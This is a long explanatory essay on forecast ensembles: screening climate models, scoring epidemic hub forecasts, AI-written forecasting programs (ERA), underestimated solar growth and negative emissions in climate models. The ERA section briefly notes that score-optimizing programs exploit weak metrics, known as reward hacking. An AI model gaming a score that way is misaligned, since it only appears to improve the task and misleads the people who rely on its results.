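A model can be wrong about global warming and still simulate rain well. In *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*, Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024) used up to 18 CMIP6 models to examine heavy monsoon rain in four regions, drought in three and fire weather in three. In most cases, they found little or no significant correlation between a model's climate sensitivity and the change it projected. They concluded that dropping models for their sensitivity alone is unjustified and could lead planners to underestimate risks. With 18 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, anyone who wants to drop a model for its sensitivity should have to show that sensitivity matters for the hazard in question. Hausfather and colleagues partly concede this, noting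 that future drought in southwestern North America is very uncertain but largely unrelated to sensitivity.

The screen also depends on a range that may be wrong. Several estimates of TCR use an emergent constraint, in which researchers plot each model's past warming against its TCR, fit a line, and read off the TCR that matches observed warming. Using temperatures up to 2024, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives a TCR of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. This is very close to the IPCC's estimate.

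Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, get 1.9 to 2.6°C. They argue that earlier estimates were too low because the eastern tropical Pacific cooled in recent decades, contrary to what models simulate, and slowed global warming. They remove an estimate of that effect from the temperature record and add satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet. The adjustment assumes that the cooling was at least partly natural variability. If they are right, every study that compared the models with the unadjusted record made the same error, so averaging three of them didn't remove it.

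The two estimates have very different consequences for the screen. Boardman and colleagues list the TCR of 31 CMIP6 models. The screen would keep 21 of them, but only nine of the 21 fall within Gyuleva's range, and the other 12 are too low. It would also drop four models that Gyuleva's range includes. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since the screen uses a 66% range and Gyuleva's is a 90% range.)

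Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models at the cool end, with a climate sensitivity below 2.5°C, also don't reproduce the trends in reflected sunlight and outgoing heat that satellites observed from 2001 to 2023. A fair screen would treat these models as strictly as the hot ones.

There is still a good case against weighting models equally for global temperature, because the number of hot models depends on which centers took part and whose code they borrowed. The case for a fixed cutoff is weaker, because a model with a TCR of 2.2°C gets full weight and one with 2.3°C gets none, though the evidence can't distinguish between them. Weights that fall off gradually would avoid this, and analysts could update them as the evidence changes. CMIP7 will soon need a weighting rule, since Hausfather reports that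 its first runs took place in spring 2026. Its organizers could set the rule before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose the weights to get a preferred answer.

For many studies of climate impacts, researchers can avoid the choice by comparing models at the same level of warming, a method that Lehner and colleagues tested on rainfall and that Hausfather and colleagues recommend. But a city deciding when to raise its flood defenses needs a date, so someone still has to judge how fast the world will warm.

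## Scoring the ensemble against what happened: epidemic hubs

It is easiest to check whether combining models works in fields where outcomes are known quickly. The epidemic hubs publish a combined forecast, wait a few weeks, then score it and each team's own forecast against the reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Each pair of quantiles a team submits bounds an interval. The 10% and 90% quantiles, for example, bound an 80% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such an interval. If a team's 80% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, the team is overconfident.

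Good coverage doesn't make a forecast useful. A team could report "between zero and a billion" in four weeks out of five and an absurd range in the fifth, and its 80% intervals would have perfect coverage. The hubs therefore also use a score that penalizes width as well as misses:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Suppose a team's 80% interval for next week's hospital admissions is 50 to 150, and the outcome is 180. The width is 100, the outcome is 30 above the interval, and 2/α is 10, so the score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. Lower scores are better. If the outcome had been 120, the team would have scored 100. A more cautious team with an interval of 20 to 200 would have scored 180 in both cases.

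The multiplier of 10 gives teams a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome is above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. A team therefore gets its best expected score by putting the upper end where it believes that chance is 10%. Statisticians call a score proper if no team can expect to improve it by reporting something it doesn't believe.

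The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome, m is the median forecast, ISₖ is the score of interval k, and K is the number of intervals. The hubs typically use 11 intervals plus the median, which requires 23 quantiles. If the team in the example submitted only the 80% interval and a median of 100, its WIS would be (½ × 80 + 0.1 × 400)/1.5, or about 53.

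*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the weighted interval score (WIS) as an extension of the absolute error to forecasts with uncertainty. If a team sets all its quantiles to the same number, its WIS is the distance between that number and the outcome. The score also splits into a part for the width of the forecast intervals and penalties for forecasting too high or too low, so a team can see whether its forecasts were vague or biased.

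Average WIS can mislead when teams forecast different weeks. Suppose team A forecasts only a quiet summer and averages 10, the same as a naive baseline. Team B averages 8 that summer and 60 the following winter, when the baseline averages 100. B's overall average of 34 looks far worse than A's 10, although B beat the baseline in both seasons and A only matched it. The hubs therefore compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, and combine the ratios into a relative WIS. A value of 0.6 relative to the baseline means 40% less error.

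### The American and European COVID-19 hubs

By May 2022 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed the 27 individual models that had forecast weekly deaths regularly between April 2020 and October 2021. Only about two-thirds were more accurate than a naive baseline that repeats the latest week's deaths and adds a range based on past weekly changes.

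The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Its relative WIS was 0.61, against 0.63 and 0.64 for the two best individual models. The lead was small, but nobody knew in April 2020 which individual models would do best. The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes, while those of three models contained only about a third.

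Forecasts four weeks ahead had around 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. In the abstract, Cramer and colleagues report that the error at 20 weeks was three to five times the error at one week, but the body of the paper gives 2.9 to 4 times. That figure is rough because it comes from the only two teams that forecast so far ahead for all 50 states. Most of the increase in error came from forecasting too few deaths, because the models underestimated the chance of another wave.

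But the baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, got worse even faster. Eleven models beat it at one week ahead and 19 at four weeks. Forecasts can therefore become less accurate further ahead and still improve more on the baseline.

The European hub covered 32 countries. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, report that over a year its ensemble scored better than 83% of the participating models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts. The ensemble's case forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but its death forecasts were about as accurate at four weeks as at one. This makes sense because deaths follow positive tests by some weeks, so recent case counts help predict next month's deaths. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to rely more on death forecasts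 than case forecasts beyond two weeks.

The organizers in Europe first averaged the teams' quantiles, but a few wildly wrong submissions made the combined intervals extremely wide, so in July 2021 they switched to the median. When Sherratt and colleagues later compared several methods, the choice between mean and median mattered more than how they weighted the models.

Ensembles don't always score best. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scored 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020 and found that the ensembles had good coverage but did not clearly beat the individual models. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a comparison for West Nile virus in the United States in which the historical average of cases beat the ensemble and most models. If a disease has a regular season and the models add little to that pattern,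 an ensemble has little extra information to combine.

### Ten seasons of influenza

FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has the longest record. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten seasons between 2014 and 2025. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models did better than mechanistic and machine learning models in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but not in the later seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions.

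Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, significantly so in four seasons. They may have learned from being scored, or the weaker teams may have dropped out. At least one team clearly did learn. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes a model that ranked 9th of 17 in 2022–23 and was among the top models in 2024–25, after its developers had fixed a flaw that made its forecasts start at the wrong level.

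The flu record also provides a real test of trained weights, which in theory gain little when models are similar or their records short. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, weighted each team by its scores over the previous two, four or six weeks, and combined the forecasts with either a weighted mean or a weighted median. The table shows the relative WIS of some of these ensembles, with the unweighted median that FluSight uses set to 1:

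| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| National, weighted mean (2 weeks) | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| National, weighted median (6 weeks) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| States, baseline | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| States, weighted median (2 weeks) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The best national method of 2024–25 had more than twice the error of the unweighted median two years earlier. In every season, at least one of the six weighted ensembles beat the unweighted one, but that isn't surprising when the best is picked after the fact. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the best choice for now. The last row is more encouraging, since a weighted median with a two-week memory won in all three seasons for the states. It deserves a test in which the organizers choose it before the season starts.

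### Scoring a projection when no scenario comes true

Projections from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub usually cover four scenarios in a two-by-two design. They are harder to score than forecasts. A projection may turn out wrong because the model is bad or because the scenario did not come true. A bad model can also look good if its error offsets a wrong assumption in the scenario.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton et al., 2023) covers 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022, with nearly 1.8 million projections in total. Four to nine teams contributed to each round, projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Howerton and colleagues first checked how closely the scenarios matched reality, then scored the models only where the match was close.

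The organizers had usually tried to choose a low and a high assumption with the truth between them. For instance, if two scenarios assume that 70% of people get vaccinated and two assume 80%, an outcome of 78% lies between them. The analysts had data to check 19 of the 28 pairs of assumptions, and 14 of those 19 enclosed the truth for most of the period. They found no suitable data for the other nine, such as how well people complied with restrictions.

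New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, the dominant variant changed in a way that did not match the scenarios. Howerton and colleagues report that an unanticipated variant arrived after an average of 22 weeks, with a median of 16. The scenarios were also already five weeks old, on average, when the projections were released.

The 22-week figure depends on what counts as close to reality. The analysts stopped counting a scenario as close once an unanticipated variant caused more than half of infections nationally, though the variant would have affected case numbers before then. They also counted the last four rounds as close throughout, because those scenarios allowed for new variants that escape immunity. There were no data to check how much immunity the real variants escaped.

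To score the models, the analysts proceeded as follows:

1. Drop every week after an unanticipated variant has become dominant. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. In the remaining weeks, compare each scenario's assumptions with what happened, and keep the closest scenario. If the data can't separate two scenarios, keep both and give each half the weight.
3. Calculate coverage and the WIS for the projections that are left.

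Suppose the scenarios combine 70% or 80% vaccination with a variant 40% or 60% more contagious than the last one. 78% of people end up vaccinated, and later studies find the variant 55% more contagious. No scenario matches exactly, but the one with 80% and 60% is closest. If a different variant takes over in week 16 of a 26-week projection, the analysts score only the first 16 weeks of that scenario.

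Some of the remaining error comes from the scenario, since slightly fewer people got vaccinated than it assumed. Howerton and colleagues suggest that teams rerun their models with the assumptions corrected to match what happened. This would be a cleaner test, provided the teams had stored the code and settings of their original runs. Otherwise, a team that knows the outcome could adjust more than the assumptions.

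If the weeks were selected perfectly and the models were sound, projections for the selected weeks of the closest scenario should score better than projections from the other scenarios and projections for the weeks after a new variant appeared. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, the ensemble's projections were sometimes accurate even though the scenario's assumptions were wrong.

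### How the scenario ensemble performed

The Hub's main ensemble, the trimmed linear pool, was more reliable than any single model in the weeks when the scenarios' assumptions held. It ranked first in 19 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome, more often than any individual model, and in the top three in 39.

Pooling also corrected some of the teams' overconfidence. A typical team's 95% intervals contained only 40–42% of the outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 78–80%. Outcomes still fell outside the ensemble's intervals about four times as often as they should have, even though the comparison covered only weeks when the scenarios were roughly right.

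The ensemble had 39–58% less error than a naive model that assumed the current level would continue. Compared with the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, it had 41% more error for hospitalizations, 48% more for cases and about twice as much for deaths. The second comparison was unfair to both sides. For most weeks, the forecasters had newer data than the scenario teams. The scenario teams had four scenarios, and analysts picked the closest one afterward, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

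These scores don't measure how well models estimate the effect of a policy, which is often what officials care about most. Two rounds informed the 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, officials needed to compare scenarios with more and fewer boosters, but only one of those futures happened. A model could project deaths accurately and still be badly wrong about how many the boosters prevented. Checking those estimates requires other evidence, such as trials or comparisons between places with different vaccination rates.

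### Turning points and new variants

The ensembles did worst when an epidemic changed direction. If most of the models extend the recent trend, the ensemble does too, and it misses the turn. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. Its least accurate four-week-ahead forecasts were for a week in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the rebound the Alpha variant caused in both countries in March 2021 was hard to predict.

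Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only on the weeks when an epidemic changed direction. A team that forecasts a surge every week will score well if analysts include only the weeks in which a surge began, because they leave out its false alarms. A model that predicted past changes in direction may therefore be no more reliable next time.

Scenario projections had the same trouble. Howerton and colleagues classified each week as rising, flat or falling, and the ensemble's median was right 43% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 33% of the time, and assuming the current trend would continue, 34%. Hospitals most need a warning in the weeks before a rise, but when cases, hospitalizations or deaths rose, the ensemble had projected a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time.

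The rounds from the summer of 2021 had the worst scores. The scenarios assumed roughly the right contagiousness for Delta, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Protection from vaccines faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people had relaxed during the early summer lull. The projections still gave officials a useful warning that cases were likely to surge again, a benefit that scores based on weekly numbers don't measure.

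The projections for the first Omicron wave were among the best, because the organizers could use early data from South Africa and the variant infected people so easily despite earlier immunity that differences between states mattered less. The next round's projections were poor again. Its scenarios specified how long immunity lasts on average and the minimum level of protection that remains, but not the shape of the decline in between. Some models turned out to be very sensitive to that shape, which a few trial runs might have revealed.

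### Forecasts from models that AI wrote

The hubs' public data and clear scores also make them a convenient test for AI systems that write forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, one such system from Google. A language model writes a program, the system runs it on past data and calculates a score such as the WIS, and a search algorithm picks which program the language model rewrites next. The algorithm mostly picks programs with good scores, but it also returns to ones it has explored less. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

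The researchers tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, after most of the season was over. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model by its performance in the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the official hub ensemble. In a second experiment, 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those were hybrids of two existing methods. That experiment covered only three forecast dates and more than 30 strategies, so a few could have won by luck.

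The larger problem was the data. Hospitals report late, and officials revise the figures. Suppose the latest week shows 60 admissions and the number later rises to 100. A team forecasting at the time sees an epidemic in decline, while a program tested months later starts from the correct 100. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the last available figure had later changed:

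| Later change in the last figure | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the hub ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data hardly changed, the two were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of Google's lead, and one forecast date in the Christmas period accounted for 28%. Bracher and Funk conclude that the later data explain almost all of the 11% gain. Rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would have been the most direct test, but the first row of the table is strong evidence for their conclusion. The AI-written models still matched an ensemble of expert teams, which Bracher and Funk call impressive.

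Google then submitted forecasts to the hubs in real time, which prevented later data from leaking into them. It began with weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV, a respiratory virus that is most dangerous to infants and old people (Google Research, 2026). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) ranks Google's forecasts first for each disease over the whole season, and Bracher and Funk accept the result.

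The success doesn't contradict their criticism of the earlier test, because Google had since changed its method. It now combined several AI-written models instead of picking the one with the best recent score. The ranking of models also changes from season to season, so one winning season doesn't show that Google will win the next.

The AI-written models weren't entirely separate from the human teams either. In 2025, ERA's most successful strategies combined methods that hub teams had described in public. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) also lists Google's model among the contributors to FluSight, so Google was partly competing against an ensemble it contributed to.

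A program that searches for the best score will exploit any weakness in the score. The ordinary WIS is measured in admissions, so a small percentage error in California can outweigh a large one in Vermont. Taking logarithms of the admissions first makes the score depend on percentage errors. Martinson and colleagues found that optimizing a log-scale measure prevented reward hacking, in which a system improves its score without doing the task better.

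## When every model errs in the same direction: solar power

Energy projections take years to check, compared with weeks for epidemic forecasts, but there is now a long record for solar power. Since about 2000, the most influential models have mostly projected too little solar capacity at too high a cost. Comparing the models didn't expose the error because nearly all of them erred in the same direction, even though they disagreed with one another.

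### The record

The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For years its central case was the New Policies Scenario. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how each outlook projected that annual installations of solar panels would stay at about their current level. The next outlook then started from the new, higher level and again projected little change.

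Critics of the agency compiled much of this record. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, covers the outlooks of 2002 to 2010. Breyer's *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind* (2015) covers the 2015 outlook, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers the 2018 outlook. The 2025 figure is the IEA's own count, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach full output only in strong sun.

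| Outlook | Projected additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2015 | about 34 GW a year on average | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2018 | a decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The gap became so large because differences in annual growth compound. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA expected capacity to grow by 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Capacity grows 5.7-fold in a decade at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Even Greenpeace, which had no reason to play down solar power, underestimated its growth between 2007 and 2010, publishing scenarios in which it slowed to 24–32% a year.

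Integrated assessment models had the same problem with costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from AMPERE, a comparison in which nine teams reported how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $770 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $540 under the most optimistic one, but it actually cost about $200.

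Averaging the projections hardly helped. The average missed by 12.4 percentage points, a squared error of 154. If no team projected rising costs, the projections all lay between 0 and 6, and because their average was 2.6, their variance was at most 2.6 × 3.4, or about 9. By the identity used earlier for combining forecasts, averaging removed at most about 5% of the projections' average squared error.

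### How much the policy assumption explains

The IEA replies that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a fair point. Creutzig says that Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity and California's renewable energy requirements increased installations much faster than anyone had anticipated. A projection that leaves out such policies should turn out too low.

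But the missing policies don't explain the whole gap. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) notes that the projections were wrong in almost every year, starting with the first year projected, and new laws rarely have much effect that quickly. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports, citing a review of the outlooks since 1993, that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power. Installations can also grow under constant policy, because the same subsidy attracts more buyers as panels get cheaper.

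The AMPERE projections allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap policy differences explain. They include scenarios with strict climate targets, yet the most optimistic result was at most 3.4 points above the average, and the average was 12.4 points too low. Even if policy differences caused all 3.4 points, they would explain only about 27% of the gap. The true share could be higher, because a general climate target is different from a subsidy for solar panels. A proper answer would require rerunning the old models with the policies that governments actually adopted.

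The IEA also publishes real forecasts, in a separate series called *Renewables*. In the October 2025 edition, the IEA forecast additions of nearly 600 GW for that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Actual additions were 605 GW, but most of the year was already over when the forecast came out. The same edition included a forecast of about 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar capacity for 2025 to 2030. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the latest edition gives the same total for 2026 to 2031. If both end years count, that averages 600 GW a year, almost the same as in 2025.

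### A learning curve and a cost floor

Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Wright's law, also called a learning curve, says that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage:

c = c₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, c is the cost, and x₀ and c₀ are their starting values. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is 0.322. The table starts with 100 GW at $1,000 per kilowatt. One column adds a floor below which the modeler doesn't let the cost fall, and the last column has a slower learning rate.

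| Cumulative capacity (GW) | 20% per doubling | 20%, with a $600 floor | 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 200 | $800 | $800 | $900 |
| 400 | $640 | $640 | $810 |
| 800 | $512 | $600 | $729 |
| 1,600 | $410 | $600 | $656 |
| 3,200 | $328 | $600 | $590 |

Suppose solar power has to fall below $500 per kilowatt to compete with coal. Without a cost floor, solar falls to that price at about 860 GW, and a model that minimizes the cost of the energy system starts to select it over coal. With the floor, the model never selects solar over coal. Testing the model against past data wouldn't reveal the problem in time, because the floor makes no difference during the first two doublings.

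The actual cost of solar modules fell by around 23% with each doubling, according to Creutzig. Way and colleagues plotted the cost floors that modelers reported between 1997 and 2020, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for cost floors.

### Other assumptions that held solar back

Modelers also limit how fast solar capacity can grow from year to year. Many integrated assessment models solve for all years at once, so they take future cost reductions into account. Without a limit, such a model could build panels faster than factories could make them to reach the lower costs further along the learning curve. But nobody knows the right limit, and one that is too strict also keeps costs up. In the example without a floor, ten years of growth at 38% lower the cost to about $355, while ten years at 19% lower it only to $571. The higher cost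 makes solar power less attractive, so the model builds less of it.

The models' starting costs were often out of date. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015) reports a complaint by the Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign organization, that solar costs in 2015 had already fallen to the levels the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040. When costs fall by 15% a year, a three-year-old figure is 63% too high. Such errors can also spread, because modelers often use IEA scenarios to calibrate the ones they produce for the IPCC, and agreement between the two is then weak evidence that either is right.

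Solar output varies with the weather and the time of day, and models can overestimate the cost of handling this variation. In *Are we too pessimistic*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues say that projections left out ways of coping with it, such as expanding the grid or shifting demand, and added inflated integration costs because the models had too little detail in space and time. For example, a model that represents a whole day by its average can't show a battery charging at noon and discharging in the evening, so the modeler has to add a penalty for variable supply and guess its size.

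Creutzig adds that models were too optimistic about solar's competitors. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power has become more expensive and that the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

A careful modeler could have defended most of these choices individually. But floors and growth limits can only make solar power more expensive or less common in a model. If nine teams choose nine different floors, their results will differ, but the errors won't cancel.

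### More scenarios from more kinds of organization

Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, compiled 1,550 scenarios from journals, companies, campaign groups and public bodies. Solar capacity in 2050 differed by a factor of about 100 between the lowest and the highest. General features, such as the type of organization, the energy model and the policy assumptions, accounted for a large portion of this uncertainty. (The share of solar power also depended strongly on the model in the IPCC's scenario database.)

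IPCC scenarios consistently had less solar capacity and higher capital costs than the other scenarios. A comparison among IPCC teams alone couldn't have shown this. Jaxa-Rozen explains in pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021) that the designers of IPCC scenarios focused on climate policy and somewhat less on technology, and that detailed modeling of solar power is relatively recent.

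Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte recommend including more kinds of models in IPCC assessments. This would help, but Greenpeace's projections show that an outside organization can make the same mistake.

### Revised models

Some modelers corrected their own work. Creutzig's co-authors included Robert Pietzcker of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which runs the REMIND model. The group updated REMIND with the observed growth and costs of solar power and revised its learning rate. Solar power's share of the world's electricity in 2050 then ranged from 30% with a pessimistic cost floor to as much as 50% with a more optimistic one. An earlier comparison of several models had given 5–17% for scenarios that kept warming below 2°C.

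Other models changed more slowly. Way and colleagues found that the solar costs in the IPCC's 2022 scenario database were still too high. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues reviewed 40 studies from 2020 onward and found that projections had improved but were still too pessimistic. Building a large solar plant cost about $500 per kilowatt on average at the end of 2023, and the studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) concludes that the future arrived decades ahead of schedule, which is true only for the upper part of that range, since reaching $160 would require costs to fall by another two-thirds.

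### Checking an ensemble against the past and a trend

A simple trend would have exposed the problem. Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law that includes chance:

ln c(t) − ln c(t−1) = −b [ln x(t) − ln x(t−1)] + u(t) + 0.19 u(t−1)

The first term on the right is the learning curve. The random term u(t) represents good and bad years, and 19% of each year's shock carries over into the next. The size of past shocks determines the width of the forecast range.

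Researchers had tested this method on 50 technologies. They picked a date in the past, estimated the learning rate and the size of the shocks using only earlier data, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Across about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. The method can't predict how many panels people will buy. The tests used actual production after the chosen date, so they show only that the method can predict costs when production is known.

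A 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020 didn't have that advantage. It used a simpler version of Wright's law and was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time. This is a single success with one technology, but AMPERE's organizers could have drawn the same curve next to the teams' results.

Before a new round, organizers can compare the teams' old projections with what happened and record whether each was too high or too low. If several rounds in a row missed in the same direction, the new one probably will too, unless the teams have found and fixed the cause. Organizers can also plot a simple trend beside the new results and ask each team that departs from it which assumption is responsible. In 2010, some teams would have had to point to a cost floor or a growth limit and give their evidence for it.

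Extrapolating a trend can also fail, because no technology grows exponentially forever. The world had about 2,800 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). At 38% growth a year, it would have about 14,000 GW in 2030. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects 6,600 GW, down from the 7,100 GW it forecast a year earlier. Growth in annual additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 12% in 2025 by the association's count, which is higher than the IEA's, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The association expects additions to fall to 612 GW in 2026, the first drop in over 20 years, mostly because of policy changes in China.

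The IEA's 2025 outlook again projects nearly flat annual solar additions. In its Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies already in place, additions average 540 GW a year through 2035, largely because grids have trouble absorbing more solar power, pv magazine reports. The agency's record is a good reason to doubt this projection, but not to raise it automatically by the size of past errors. SolarPower Europe also lists crowded grids and too little storage among the main obstacles, so the evidence for a slowdown now is stronger than the evidence for the old cost floors was.

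## When every model relies on the same option: negative emissions

The models that projected too little solar power also relied heavily on a technology that hardly existed. In most of their scenarios for keeping warming below 2°C, people remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The models agreed on this largely because every team had answered the same question, but a reader of the IPCC's reports could easily take the agreement as evidence that such removal is necessary.

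### Removing carbon dioxide from the air

Negative emissions occur when people remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Planting forests is the oldest method, and direct air capture, which filters the gas out with machines, is one of the newest. The models mostly used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Crops or trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station or ethanol plant turns them into energy, and the operator captures the gas released and stores it underground. If the crops or trees grow back, the air ends up with less carbon dioxide, and the operator also has energy to sell.

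If the world emits 10 billion tons a year and removes 4 billion, its net emissions are 6 billion. If it removes 14 billion, they are minus 4 billion, or net negative. Removals that only offset remaining emissions, such as those from aircraft, help to stop further warming, while net negative emissions can bring the temperature back down.

### Why the cheapest path removes carbon late

Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so modelers often give a model a carbon budget for the whole century and have it calculate the cheapest way to stay within it. If the budget is 1,000 billion tons, the world can meet it by emitting that much and then stopping, or by emitting 1,400 billion tons and later removing 400 billion, although the second path makes the world hotter in between. This extra heat usually adds no cost in the model, because most of these studies leave out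 the damage from climate change.

Discounting makes late removal look cheap. Suppose removing a ton in 2080 costs $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that cost is worth 200/1.05⁵⁰, or about $17, in 2030. At 2% it is worth about $74. If cutting a ton of emissions in 2030 costs $50, the model chooses to remove the ton in 2080 at the 5% rate but to cut it in 2030 at the 2% rate, even though the cost of the removal technology hasn't changed.

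Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, report that detailed integrated assessment models use rates of around 5–6%. They first studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Emissions without any policy stay at B, and cutting a share a of them has a marginal cost of γaᵝ. The cheapest way to meet the budget is then a carbon price that rises at the discount rate r:

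p(t) = p₀ e^(rt)

This is the Hotelling rule, which economists first worked out for mines and other resources that run out. If the discounted price were lower in one year than in another, moving some of the cuts to the cheaper year would save money. Emissions follow from the price:

E(t) = B [1 − (p(t)/γ)^(1/β)]

Once the price passes γ, the cost of cutting the last ton, emissions fall below zero. For example, suppose that B is 40 billion tons a year from 2020 to 2100, β is 2 and the budget is 1,000 billion tons:

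| Discount rate | Cut in 2020 | Year of net zero | Net removal afterward (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 2081 | about 200 |
| 2% | 45% | 2100 | none |

The two rows have the same budget and the same technology, so the 200 billion tons of net removal are due entirely to the discount rate.

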